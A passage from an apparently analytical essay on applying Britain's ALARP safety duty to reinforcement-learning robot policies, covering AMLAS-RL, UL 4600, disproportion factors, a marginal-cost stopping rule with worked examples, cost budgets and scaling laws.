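The York team designed AMLAS for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the stop-sign software does. A policy trained by reinforcement learning learns from the rewards its actions produce. Festor and colleagues nevertheless applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. According to Paterson and colleagues, the first two stages were a significant challenge in that project because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what unsafe treatment was.

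*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. The largest change is in stage 3, where plans for training, internal testing and verification replace three fixed data sets because a policy gathers its own experience. The verification plan stays hidden from the developers. The stage 4 log must also include the reward function, because a policy can earn a high reward by behaving in ways that nobody wanted.

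Their worked example is close to the warehouse robot. A simulated two-wheeled vehicle has to carry goods to a destination while avoiding an obstacle and, as far as possible, eight unsafe zones. The simulator places everything at random for each mission. The vehicle receives 48 distance readings and sets the speed of each wheel. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step. A collision ends the mission, and anyone who goes to retrieve a damaged vehicle is at risk.

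Imrie and colleagues set three safety requirements. The vehicle must reach its destination with energy left in at least 60% of missions. It must spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, because a longer stay could put the goods at substantial risk. It may collide with the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

The developers chose deep deterministic policy gradient, a standard algorithm that trains one network to select actions and another to estimate how much reward those actions will eventually bring. They rewarded the vehicle for getting closer to its destination, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. These penalties determine how much progress the policy will give up to avoid a collision. The developers logged the reward function but did not have to explain why a collision should count as much as 100 steps in an unsafe zone. Based on past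 experience, they planned to train for 500 episodes at first. An episode ended when the vehicle arrived, collided or reached 500 steps.

The next table gives the results. Its last column comes from a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle, which the verification team built from 5,000 further missions.

| | Requirement | Internal tests | General verification | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
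|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions | | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Destination reached with energy left | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collisions | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The policy passed the developers' internal tests, and it also passed when the verification team tested it on randomly placed missions. But when the team started the vehicle 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, it failed the requirements on arrivals and unsafe zones, though it met the one on collisions. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the developers should go back to stage 3 and reconsider their plans. The separate verification was useful because it found a weakness that the averages had hidden.

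The passes are weaker than they look. The second requirement limits the vehicle to 20 steps in an unsafe zone, but the team compared that limit with an average, and an average of 15.94 is compatible with many missions far above 20. The arrival rate met its limit by a margin of only 0.2 percentage points, which is weak evidence even from 1,000 missions. If 60.2% of missions succeeded and 7.56% ended in a collision, the other 32% or so ran out of energy.

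The published formulas also contain errors that a reviewer of a real safety case would have to query. The reward function subtracts costs that are already negative, so as printed it would reward the vehicle for a collision. In the model-checking properties, the codes for arriving and colliding are swapped. A policy learns whatever the formula in the software rewards, but the results suggest that these errors are only in the paper.

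For the ALARP duty, the 7.56% collision rate matters more than any of this. Because it is below the limit, AMLAS-RL does not prompt the developers to ask whether another 500 episodes would have reduced it at little cost. Their training plan allows further training only if the records show that the policy is not ready for testing. Those records also don't establish whether the policy was still improving when training stopped, because the published plot shows successes as a running total, which can only rise.

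The sacrifice would probably have been small. Another 500 training episodes would take at most 250,000 simulated steps, and repeating all the tests in the table would take up to about 1.7 million (6,750 missions of up to 250 steps each). By comparison, an operator running 10,000 missions a year at the internal-test collision rate would have about 750 collisions, each with a vehicle that somebody might have to retrieve. Further training might not have helped, and with this type of algorithm it can make a policy worse. In that case, the developers could have kept the first policy and would have had a documented reason for doing so.

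Imrie and colleagues treat safety filters similarly. They suggest that if the vehicle failed its tests in stage 6, the team might add a filter that overrides the policy with an action known to be safe. Under HSE's approach, the team would consider a filter from the beginning, whether or not the vehicle had failed.

### UL 4600

UL 4600, whose third edition came out in 2023, covers the entire product. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) notes that the standard requires an assurance case, a broader term for a structured argument like a safety case, for the system's whole life cycle. The safety case must cover long lists of hazards, faults and common mistakes, including sensor failures, poor maintenance and misuse by the public. The developer must also have the case assessed independently.

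The standard contains no figure for acceptable risk. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the consultancy Adelard, place it among approaches that set high-level objectives without prescribing exactly how to demonstrate them. They see a growing trend towards such approaches for new technology, where there is little experience on which to base detailed rules. The Norwegian certification company DNV has published a recommended practice for AI systems that also relies on claims backed by evidence.

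UL 4600 therefore lets a developer choose its own criterion, such as ALARP or being safer than a competent human driver. If the robot company chose "no more than one contact in a thousand hours" and thoroughly proved that it met this limit, an assessor could accept the case even if a wider safety margin would have halved the contacts at almost no cost. The company could then comply with UL 4600 and still breach the 1974 Act.

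UL 4600 is stronger on what happens after release. It requires developers to define safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the safety case still hold in use. If the safety case assumes that pickers rarely step into the robot's path from behind a shelf, the developer has to count how often they do. The developer has to revisit the safety case if the readings are bad, but not if they are good and a better training method has appeared.

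### Safety as a set of constraints

Philip Koopman, an engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, and the law professor William Widen doubt that reducing total risk is the right way to define safety for autonomous vehicles. They propose, in McGeorge and Glomsrud's summary, that safety means satisfying a set of safety constraints rather than optimising to reduce risk. One constraint will usually be that the developer has reduced risk sufficiently in the traditional sense. Others can cover risks to society and legal and ethical issues. McGeorge and Glomsrud adopt the idea and apply it to complex systems in general, autonomous or not.

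Using several constraints prevents good performance on one from making up for failure on another. If the robot company limited the risk to each worker as well as the fleet's average risk, a fleet that exceeded the limit for one worker would fail, however good its average. The company could also require robots to obey the site's traffic rules and never block a fire exit. An average collision rate would not show violations of either rule.

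The drawback is that each constraint is a threshold, and a developer who meets them all has nothing more to do. The vehicle in AMLAS-RL, for example, had three constraints, and a collision rate of 9.9% would have satisfied the third just as a rate of 1% would.

Koopman and Widen also argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that ALARP may be too rigorous, too lax or both for immature technology. They compare it with absence of unreasonable risk, the usual criterion in standards for road vehicles. ALARP is in some ways more demanding, because it requires further reductions beyond that point if they are practicable. But with a new technology, there may be no practicable way to bring the risk down to a level that the people affected would accept, so a developer could satisfy ALARP with a system that is still dangerous.

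HSE's framework mostly answers the charge of laxity, because a risk in the unacceptable band normally rules out the activity even if nobody can practicably reduce it. But HSE's figures for that band cover only the risk of death. A developer could take every practicable measure and stay below those figures with a robot that often bruised people but never killed anyone. A separate constraint on minor injuries would help in such cases.

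The gross disproportion test limits how much rigour a developer must apply, though the stopping point is hard to locate when each further step is cheap. A developer could combine the two ideas by making "no reasonably practicable measure remains" one of its constraints, and researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institutes have proposed two complementary acceptance criteria for AI components. Unlike the developer's other constraints, this one would depend on what else the developer could do as well as on how the policy behaves.

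Koopman and Widen also think the usual definition of a safety case is incomplete for autonomous systems. The definition they quote, from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, ties safety to a given operating environment. Without a driver to notice when conditions have changed, an autonomous system has to detect for itself that it has left that environment. For the warehouse robot, that could mean recognising that contractors have moved the shelving or that a delivery of loose film has covered the floor. The developer would need to claim in the safety case that the robot can detect such changes, and would have to consider how much further to improve that ability.

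### Putting an ALARP claim into a safety case

Some British guidance on safety cases does begin with the duty. *Edwards* applies to robots on nuclear sites as it does to robots in warehouses, and *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) describes how nuclear operators choose mitigations through "optioneering", which compares alternatives with the aim of reducing risk to ALARP. A robot is accepted for a particular task at a particular location only if the risk is shown to be tolerable and ALARP. However, the paper assumes that an earlier study has established the need for an autonomous robot. An option study that compares a robot with a person in a protective suit is much more familiar than one that compares a robot's policy with the same policy after another week of training, and a company could complete the first without starting the second.

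Bloomfield and colleagues come closer to making the learned component part of the ALARP argument. They wrote their safety case templates for the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, assuming that UK law and some defence requirements would apply. The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a sensor that uses machine learning, a safety monitor and changes to the system over time. They say that showing a system is acceptably safe typically includes showing that the risk is tolerable and ALARP. The top claim of the case then depends on the options the developer rejected as well as the requirements the system met.

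For a learned component, that would mean the robot company has to consider each design measure that could plausibly improve it, such as further training, a smaller cost budget, more varied simulations or a different network, and give a reason for each one it rejected. It would also have to consider measures outside the policy. The monitor template, for instance, has separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, and a behaviour guard does much the same job as a safety filter.

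Bloomfield and colleagues also have a method for testing such claims, which AMLAS does not include in the same form. The developer deliberately looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, for example by building a counter-case to try to refute the claim. Rebutting defeaters are reasons to think the claim false, while undercutting defeaters only weaken the support for it. The developer then adds evidence until the doubts are no longer significant. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops to find defeaters for the templates, with people from the Ministry of Defence and outside experts from the United States and Germany.

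Suppose the robot company claims that its collision risk is ALARP. A reviewer could raise a rebutting defeater by arguing that another 500 episodes of training would cut collisions by a tenth for a few hundred pounds. An undercutting defeater might be that the company tried only one training algorithm, so it doesn't know what the others would have achieved. To answer the first, the company has to run the extra training or give a well-supported estimate of its effect and cost. To answer the second, it could try another algorithm or show that similar machines gained little from changing algorithms.

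Either answer would give the company evidence beyond the fact that the policy meets its target. The reviewer could then raise the same doubt about 1,000 more episodes, or 501, so the company also has to decide how finely to divide its list of measures.

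## What counts as one option when a mitigation can be turned up by degrees

Options are easiest to appraise when they are separate measures. Suppose the robot company is considering a barrier along the busiest aisle, a warning light on each robot and a second emergency-stop sensor. Each is clearly one option, so the company can estimate what each would cost and how many injuries it would prevent, then decide on them one by one.

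Whether further training counts as reasonably practicable can depend on how much of it is assessed at once. If a reviewer proposes one more hour for £200, the company will struggle to refuse, and the reviewer can propose another hour the next day. But the company can also assess six months of training as a single item, show that the total cost far exceeds the benefit, and do no more training.

American nuclear regulators face a similar problem. For about 50 years the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required firms to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which means below the legal limits where possible. WXXI News reports in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) that the commission now proposes to drop the requirement. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a road with a limit of 55 miles an hour and a second rule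 that drivers go as slowly as reasonably achievable, which could mean 50, 45 or 25. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, objects that without ALARA companies would lose an incentive to maintain practices that have protected workers and the public.

Nieh's driver could find an answer by looking at how much time each reduction in speed adds. A 55-mile journey takes an hour at the limit. Slowing from 55 to 50 adds six minutes, while slowing from 30 to 25 adds 22. Each further reduction of the same size adds more time than the last, and at some speed the gain in safety no longer justifies the extra minutes. To find that speed, the driver needs a rate of exchange between minutes and injuries. In Britain, the disproportion factor is part of that rate.

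### The disproportion factor in figures

Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a firm can leave out a measure if its cost divided by the money value of the harm it prevents is greater than the disproportion factor.

The best-known figures come from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. John Locke, a former director general of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about 2 where the risk was low and about 10 where it was high. ONR's guide *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, last issued in October 2025, still gives these figures. HSE calls them rules of thumb and adds that its major hazards inspectors used similar ones. It also says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a disproportion gross.

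In an instruction it has since withdrawn, HSE gave inspectors of major hazards a factor of at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for risks close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary with unacceptable risk. Inspectors had to use their judgement between those points. HSE also told them that a firm had to adopt any measure with a ratio of 1 or less, and perhaps 2 or less, because the estimates were too uncertain to tell 2 from 1.

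HSE's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion could kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE values each death at £1,336,800 and each injury at between £300 and £207,200, in 2003 prices. Eliminating the risk is worth only £9,283, because the chance of an explosion during the plant's life is 1 in 4,000. HSE considers a disproportion factor above 10 unlikely even with consequences this severe, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000, and would have to justify using a smaller factor.

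The inputs to a cost-benefit calculation can be wrong by a factor of 3 or more. HSE is not convinced when a measure fails the test by less than a factor of 3, unless the firm has used the most cautious values. If a robot company without such values finds a cost-to-benefit ratio of 4 and the disproportion factor is 3, the measure exceeds the limit by only a third, which is weak evidence that it is not reasonably practicable.

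### Whether the disproportion has to be gross

In *Baker*, Lord Mance objected to reading a required degree of disproportion into the statute, under which the employer has "simply to show that he did all that was reasonably practicable". On that view the factor could be close to 1. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025), a note from the law firm Burges Salmon, presents the remark as the Supreme Court's criticism of the gross disproportion test. This slightly overstates the remark, which did not decide the case. Lord Mance was also not discussing the word "gross", though his reasoning would apply to it at least as strongly.

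The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which produced the Fingleton review, took up the objection in November 2025. It recommended secondary legislation under the 1974 Act to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate, considering the level of risk from many sides. Burges Salmon had lobbied for the change, and Nail says the Taskforce's test is substantively the same as the one his firm proposed.

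Ministers accepted the Taskforce's recommendations in principle, but in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) they promise to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, which suggests that the phrase will survive. They planned to consult by summer 2026 and finalise any changes before the end of the year, but the programme as a whole is running late. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that the Centre for British Progress found some clarifications of risk definitions were over 90 days overdue at the end of September. These are probably the definitions of tolerable and broadly acceptable risk that an expert panel was due to deliver in June.

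A warehouse is not a nuclear site, so the new definition would not apply to the robot company directly. For now the company should expect an inspector to use a factor above 1 and know how much its answer depends on that factor.

### Rules on splitting and bundling

British regulators don't say how finely to divide a measure that can be increased by degrees, but several of their rules limit how a firm can split or combine costs and risks.

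Britain's rail regulator, ORR, wants firms to judge disproportion at the level of the activity that could cause harm. If a precaution on one piece of equipment costs a proportionate amount for the risk there, the firm should take it, and can't refuse by adding up the cost across all its similar items. The robot company therefore couldn't reject a £200 sensor on the grounds that fitting 1,000 robots would cost £200,000, because the benefit also multiplies by 1,000.

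Training is different because the company pays for a run once and every robot in the fleet gets the improved policy. The cost and the risk reduction have to cover the same set of machines, so it would be misleading to compare the whole cost of the run with the injuries at one warehouse, or the cost of 1,000 sensors with the risk from one robot.

HSE expects duty-holders to assess risk across the whole system, not just one hazard, location or slice of time. However, if a measure would cost too much to use everywhere, they have to consider using it only where the risk is particularly high or the cost particularly low. For example, if a one-metre margin around people would slow the whole fleet too much, a developer could easily apply it only beside the loading bay, where pickers step out from behind lorries.

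ONR similarly expects nuclear firms to document partial options and combinations of options, and to begin with the safest one. A firm may also introduce a simple measure quickly and follow it with a more complete one. To meet ONR's expectations, a company that lists six months of training as an option would have to list one month and three months as well.

Each of these rules stops a firm from making a measure look too expensive, but they don't establish when the next small step has become too expensive, which is the question the reviewer with the £200 hour raised.

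### A required slope and a separate ceiling

The Fraunhofer researchers who proposed two acceptance criteria for AI components plot the chance of a dangerous AI failure against the developer's effort. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. They express the ALARP duty as a required slope, α, which is the reduction in the chance of failure divided by the effort it takes. The developer has to carry on as long as some measure achieves at least that much reduction for the effort.

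They combine this with a fixed ceiling on failures, for much the same reason that Koopman and Widen think ALARP may be too lax for immature technology. A state-of-the-art program for recognising traffic signs might misread one stop sign in 200. That could be the lowest error rate that is reasonably practicable, yet a car that relied on the program would regularly fail to give way. The ceiling could be set by comparing the system with the human drivers it replaces, on the principle that automation should cause fewer accidents on average than they do.

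The worked example is a mobile robot that has to recognise when a person is giving it right of way. The ceiling allows the robot to see such a signal where there was none in at most one of N cases. Because tests cover only a sample of situations, the developer also has to show with a chosen confidence that the robot meets the ceiling, such as less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of confirming the claim wrongly. Showing this takes more effort than just reaching the ceiling. Depending on the product, either the slope or the ceiling determines how much the developer has to spend.

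The researchers also divide the evidence between the two criteria. Building and analysing the model contributes to the ALARP claim, because those activities improve the model. Final testing on unseen data contributes only to the claim about the ceiling, because nobody uses its results to improve the model. The robot company's records of rejected training methods would then belong to the ALARP claim, and its collision tests to the claim about the ceiling.

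α needs one adjustment for British law. The researchers let it vary with the state of technology and with the business case for the product. HSE would accept the state of technology as a reason, and the business case only to the extent that it reflects lost deliveries, not because the project would stop being viable.

### The marginal rule

The required slope can be calculated from the disproportion factor. Let x be the amount of a measure, such as the number of training runs. Let C(x) be its total cost and H(x) the number of injuries expected over the robots' working life. Let V be the money value of preventing one injury and F the disproportion factor. If the company increases x by a small amount Δ, then approximately

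extra sacrifice = C′(x) · Δ

value of the injuries prevented = V · |H′(x)| · Δ

where C′ and H′ are the rates at which cost and injuries change with x. The company has to take the step if the sacrifice is no more than F times the benefit. Δ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

C′(x) ≤ F · V · |H′(x)|

The developer keeps increasing the mitigation until the two sides are equal. This answers the reviewer's point about the £200 hour, because slicing a measure more thinly does not make it more worthwhile. A tenth of the training costs a tenth as much, but it also removes only about a tenth as much risk. The hour looks cheap only against the whole risk from the robot, and the company should compare its cost with the risk that the hour would remove. In the Fraunhofer researchers' notation, α is 1/(F · V), so with a factor F of 3 and a value V of £100,000, the company must buy any measure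 that prevents at least one injury for every £300,000 spent.

An invented example shows how the rule works. Suppose a training run costs £50,000 and the fleet causes 2/√x injuries a year after x runs. The robots will work for three years, so the expected total is H(x) = 6/√x. The company values preventing an injury at £100,000, which lies between HSE's 2003 figures for a serious injury and a permanently incapacitating one. The remaining harm is then worth £600,000/√x, and it falls at a rate of £300,000/x^(3/2) per run. The company stops where

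50,000 = F × 300,000 / x^(3/2)

x* = (6F)^(2/3)

With a factor of 3, x* is 18^(2/3), or about 6.9 runs, and with a factor of 1 it is about 3.3. The company can only buy whole runs, so the next table shows what each run achieves.

| Run | Injuries prevented over three years | Value of preventing them | Cost of the run divided by that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1.76 | £175,700 | 0.28 |
| 3rd | 0.78 | £77,900 | 0.64 |
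| 4th | 0.46 | £46,400 | 1.08 |
| 5th | 0.32 | £31,700 | 1.58 |
| 6th | 0.23 | £23,400 | 2.14 |
| 7th | 0.18 | £18,200 | 2.75 |
| 8th | 0.15 | £14,600 | 3.41 |
| 30th | 0.02 | £1,900 | 26.7 |

At a factor of 3, the company must pay for seven runs but can refuse the eighth. If Lord Mance's objection prevailed and the factor fell to 1, it could stop after three. A factor of 10 would require 15. The dispute over the word "gross" therefore makes a large difference in this example, although a factor ten times larger requires only five times as many runs. Uncertainty has a similar effect. If the company could not rule out three times as many injuries as it had estimated, a cautious calculation would require 14 runs.

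### Why the whole package is the wrong comparison

HSE advises weighing each option against the present situation and expecting the safest one that passes. If an inspector took this advice literally, the robot company would have to do well over seven runs.

Suppose the company has done one run and considers jumping straight to 30. The other 29 would cost £1.45 million and prevent injuries worth about £490,000. That ratio of 2.96 is just within the factor of 3, which is reached at about 30.5 runs. But most of the benefit comes from the first few runs, and it allows the later ones to pass when all are judged together. Going from seven runs to 30 would cost £1.15 million and prevent injuries worth £117,000, a ratio of almost 10. The 30th run alone costs nearly 27 times what it saves, although HSE thinks a factor above 10 unlikely even for an explosion that could kill 20 people. Lowering the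 factor to 1 does not remove the problem, because the package test would still accept nine runs, although each run after the third costs more than it saves.

The literal reading also makes the duty depend on how many runs the company has already done. A company that had done one run would have to go to 30, one that had done three would have to go to 14, and one that had done seven would not have to do any more. The company that had done least would face the heaviest demand, and could reduce it by doing the first few runs before any appraisal.

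The same test can be too lenient. If the company offers a single package of 40 runs, the ratio is 3.9, so it can reject the package. If nobody lists a smaller option, the company can then stay at one run, even though a second run would cost little more than a quarter of what it saves.

The marginal rule fits the duty better, because the test in *Edwards* weighs the sacrifice for a measure against the risk averted by that measure. The 30th run averts only the last 0.02 of an injury, and the company can't credit it with the 1.76 that the second run prevented. The starting point also makes no difference under the marginal rule, as long as each extra run averts less harm than the one before. A company that starts with the safest option, as ONR advises, and works down from 30 runs by dropping each one that fails the test will also arrive at seven.

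HSE's wording is sensibly meant to stop a firm from choosing a cheap measure when a better one is reasonably practicable. The marginal rule largely prevents this too, because the firm must move from the cheaper measure to the better one unless the extra sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. The two readings give different results only when the better measure as a whole is reasonably practicable but the extra step is not. In that case an inspector could cite HSE's text against the company, and the leading cases do not settle the point. The company should therefore record both calculations and explain why it relied on the cost of the last step.

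Bundling is sometimes correct, because several steps can share a cost. Suppose the robots already use a policy from four runs, and releasing any new policy requires £60,000 of re-testing, however many runs went into it. A fifth run would then cost £110,000 and prevent injuries worth £31,700, a ratio of 3.47, so it fails. But the fifth, sixth and seventh runs together would cost £210,000 and prevent injuries worth £73,200, a ratio of 2.87, so they pass. A company that assessed each run separately, charging the full £60,000 to each, could keep rejecting improvements indefinitely.

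One option is the smallest change that the company can make and release separately, together with its costs. Steps that share a cost should be grouped into one option, and the rest should be treated separately. HSE similarly asks firms to install safety measures during planned shutdowns, because a measure that would not justify stopping the plant may be worth taking when the plant is already stopped. If the company already plans to re-test the robot for a new warehouse layout, it can't count that re-testing as a cost of an extra training run.

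### Why a flat curve doesn't settle the matter

The Fraunhofer researchers don't give a number for α. Since nobody has agreed how many passes over the data or which network size is enough, they suggest that developers monitor the gain from each quality measure and stop when that gain reaches a reasonable saturation. A developer searching at random for better training settings, for example, continues as long as the model shows reasonable improvements.

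This is practical advice, but it omits the two quantities that the duty compares, which are the harm a run would prevent and the cost of the run. Suppose the robot company stops when a further run would cut injuries by less than 5%. In the example, it would stop after the tenth run, the last to achieve 5%. It would stop there whether each injury were a bruise or a death, and whether each run cost £50 or £5 million, because the percentages don't depend on severity or cost.

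The number of runs the marginal rule requires depends on the value placed on an injury. At £100,000 per injury, the company needs only seven of the ten runs. At £10,000, two would be enough. At £1 million, it would need 32, although the last would cut injuries by only 1.6% and the curve would look flat on a graph long before that. Cutting the price of a run from £50,000 to £5,000 would have the same effect as raising the value of an injury tenfold, so a flat curve is a weaker reason to stop for a developer with cheap computing than for one who pays a great deal for each run.

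A flat curve shows that a measure has a small effect. To show gross disproportion, the developer also has to show that the measure costs a great deal compared with that effect. The curve can mislead too, since developers often plot average error or reward, which may level off while rare collisions are still becoming rarer. Another reason is that training can stall for a long time and then improve again.

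This last possibility is also a problem for the marginal rule. If the eighth run would achieve nothing but the ninth would halve the injuries, a developer who looked only one step ahead would stop too early. The rule gives a single correct stopping point only when returns diminish steadily. Where there is evidence that they don't, perhaps from similar robots, the developer should also test a longer step that goes past the runs with no benefit.

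### Several measures at once

The company in the example has considered only one measure, so its seven runs may still fall short of the duty. Suppose it could also buy a safety filter for £200,000 that stops nine injuries in ten. With the filter in place, each training run prevents a tenth as many injuries. At a factor of 3, the second run is still only just worth doing, and the third is not. The filter and two runs cost £300,000 and leave 0.42 expected injuries over three years, while seven runs without a filter cost £350,000 and leave 2.27.

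If the company had already paid for seven runs when somebody suggested the filter, it would still have to buy the filter, because the filter would prevent 2.04 injuries, worth £204,000, for £200,000. It would have been cheaper to consider the measures together at the start.

When measures interact like this, the company has to compare combinations, as HSE and ONR both expect. In the best combination of freely adjustable measures, the last pound spent on each removes about the same amount of risk. If an extra pound spent on wider margins would prevent more injuries than an extra pound spent on training, the company should shift money to the margins until both would prevent the same number. The cost of removing one more unit of risk is then about the same for each of these measures, which gives the company a single figure for the whole robot to compare with F · V.

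### The price inside every cost budget

A cost budget also contains a price of risk, although the developer may never have chosen one. Mathematicians solve the constrained problem by adding a penalty for exceeding the budget d. With J_R(π) as the policy's expected reward and J_C(π) as its expected cost, this gives the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

The number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is zero or more. It sets how much reward the policy loses for each unit of cost above the budget. At the solution, λ takes a particular value, λ*. Write J_R*(d) for the highest reward that any policy can achieve within the budget d. If this best reward changes smoothly as d changes, then

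λ* = dJ_R*(d)/dd

At a given risk budget, λ* is the reward the developer would gain by loosening the budget by one unit, or lose by tightening it by one. If λ* is zero, the budget isn't restricting the policy, and the developer could tighten it without losing reward.

The warehouse robot has a budget of 0.001 contacts an hour. Suppose its reward is the number of deliveries, and tightening the budget to 0.0009 would reduce deliveries by 0.02 an hour. The company would then lose 0.02/0.0001, or 200, deliveries for each contact avoided. If it earns 50 pence per delivery and keeps the budget at 0.001, it is refusing to give up £100 to prevent a robot from hitting someone.

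HSE's 2003 figures value a minor cut or bruise at £300 and a serious injury at £20,500. If one contact in 100 is serious and the rest are minor, the average contact is worth about £500. With a factor of 3, the company has to pay up to about £1,500 to avoid one. It should keep tightening the budget until avoiding one more contact reaches that price, which is equivalent to 3,000 deliveries. The company must also count the cost of retraining, which λ leaves out because the constrained problem covers only the robot's performance.

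A developer who chooses a round number for d still sets a penalty λ for each contact, because the budget, the task and the robot together determine λ. The same limit might barely reduce task performance on an empty warehouse floor and reduce it a great deal on a crowded one. A developer can instead choose λ and accept whatever contact rate results, as the engineers did when they gave their simulated vehicle a penalty of 10 for each collision.

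Lagrangian training methods adjust λ as they go, so the training log may already contain an estimate of the reward lost per contact avoided. But rescaling the reward rescales λ by the same factor, and many reward functions include terms, such as a bonus for smooth steering, that have no obvious value in pounds. λ may also still be oscillating when training ends. A more reliable method is to train policies at two nearby budgets, count the deliveries and contacts of each, and divide the difference in deliveries by the difference in contacts.

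In theory, the performance lost per unit of risk reduction never falls as the risk limit tightens, provided the developer can mix policies by choosing among them at random, so there is one point at which to stop. Real training searches only the policies that one network can represent and doesn't always find the best of them. The measured loss may therefore rise and fall, and the developer should check several limits before deciding that the next one would lose too much performance.

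### The option of a conventional controller

So far the company has assumed it will use a trained policy and asked how safe to make it. An appraisal should also include a conventional controller, which follows rules written by engineers. For a new installation, where nobody can separate the cost of safety from the cost of building, HSE starts from an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice. For the warehouse, that would be a driverless truck on fixed routes.

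*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), a paper on complex models in safety-critical engineering, defines model risk as the expected consequences of wrong or unhelpful outputs. Its central comparison weighs that risk against the new model's benefits and the risk of existing practice, which is not zero. If the conventional truck hurts more people than the trained robot would, safety is no reason to choose the truck, and the company only has to decide how far to improve the policy.

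If a conventional controller is safer than the trained policy, whether the company has to choose it can depend on when the company makes the comparison. Suppose the controller would cost £150,000 to build, earn £300,000 less from deliveries over three years, and cause 1.5 injuries, compared with 2.27 for a policy trained for seven runs. Choosing the controller prevents 0.77 injuries, worth £77,000, so at a factor of 3 the company would have to accept a sacrifice of up to about £230,000. Before training begins, the controller also saves the £350,000 that the runs would cost, so the net sacrifice is £100,000 and the company has to choose the controller. After the runs, that money has already been spent, so the sacrifice is £450,000 and the company doesn't have to choose it.

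Once the policy is trained, the company cannot recover the £350,000. Switching to the controller would now be a sacrifice of £450,000, which is grossly disproportionate, so the company may keep the policy. A developer that trains first and appraises later therefore has a defence it would not have had at the start. This is a strong reason to compare the options at the design stage, and an inspector would be entitled to ask why the company had not done so.

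The developer might reply that its whole business is selling robots that learn. HSE accepts that it can't reject a design if the essence of the business would be impossible without it, and that the duty is then to reduce the risks of that design, but it expects such cases to be rare. The argument would be weak for the warehouse operator, whose business is moving goods and can be done in several ways, even if it had some force for the developer.

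### Harms that outweigh any sacrifice

The marginal rule needs a value for the harm, and a very large value can outweigh every other consideration. This problem came up in 2026 in work on safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, where the harm may be a catastrophe. Suppose a disaster would do £1 trillion of damage. Reducing its probability by one in a million is then worth £1 million, and at a factor of 10 the developer would have to spend up to £10 million on that reduction and up to £10 million more on the next one in a million. If someone regards the harm as infinitely bad, the test requires every measure with any chance of helping, however expensive, and can't rank one measure above another.

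Regulators have faced milder versions of this. HSE thinks it right to give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten that kill one each. For major chemical hazards, though, HSE later moved away from building that aversion into its formulas, after research cast doubt on it, and used the expected number of deaths instead. The same guidance, now withdrawn, suggested 10 as an upper value for the factor in the tolerable region. Above that region, HSE expected firms to reduce the risk almost regardless of cost and did not think cost-benefit analysis applied.

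A cap on the factor keeps the required spending finite if the value of the harm is finite, but it doesn't make the figure reliable. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the probability of something that has never happened, and a small change in the guess moves the required spending by millions of pounds. HSE told its major hazards inspectors to apply the precautionary principle when there was good reason to fear serious harm and the science was too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule a measure out with confidence. A developer therefore couldn't defend refusing a measure with its own rough estimate.

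The separate ceiling is more useful here than the slope. The developer, or preferably a regulator, would decide what probability of catastrophe is too high for the system to operate, and the developer would have to show that the system was below it. The slope could still help rank measures, because comparing them by the reduction in probability per pound doesn't require a value for the catastrophe. If every measure on the list leaves the risk above the ceiling, the developer can still choose not to deploy the system.

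## What more training and tighter budgets cost

To apply the marginal rule, the robot company must know how quickly collisions fall as it adds training and how many deliveries it loses as it lowers the cost budget d. Researchers have measured both relationships, but mostly in simulators, where they count unsafe events rather than injuries.

### How failures fall as training grows

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured the relationship for driving in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They work for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and trained 84 models on records of 447,000 hours of driving by the company's human safety drivers. Each model learned by imitation. It was trained to predict, from five seconds of traffic, how the car and the road users around it moved over the next 11 seconds. The models ranged from 900,000 to 118 million adjustable numbers, and the compute,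 meaning the number of arithmetic operations used in training, varied by a factor of more than 100.

The team then turned the models into driving policies and ran them through simulated scenarios lasting 30 seconds. A policy failed a scenario if it caused a collision, or if it got significantly further or less far along the route than the human driver had. Failures fell as a power law in compute, towards a constant:

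failures(C) = a · C^(−k) + K

Here C is the compute, a and k are positive numbers fitted to the results, and K is the number of failures that more compute would not remove. The invented injury curve in the warehouse example, 2/√x, has k = 0.5 and K = 0.

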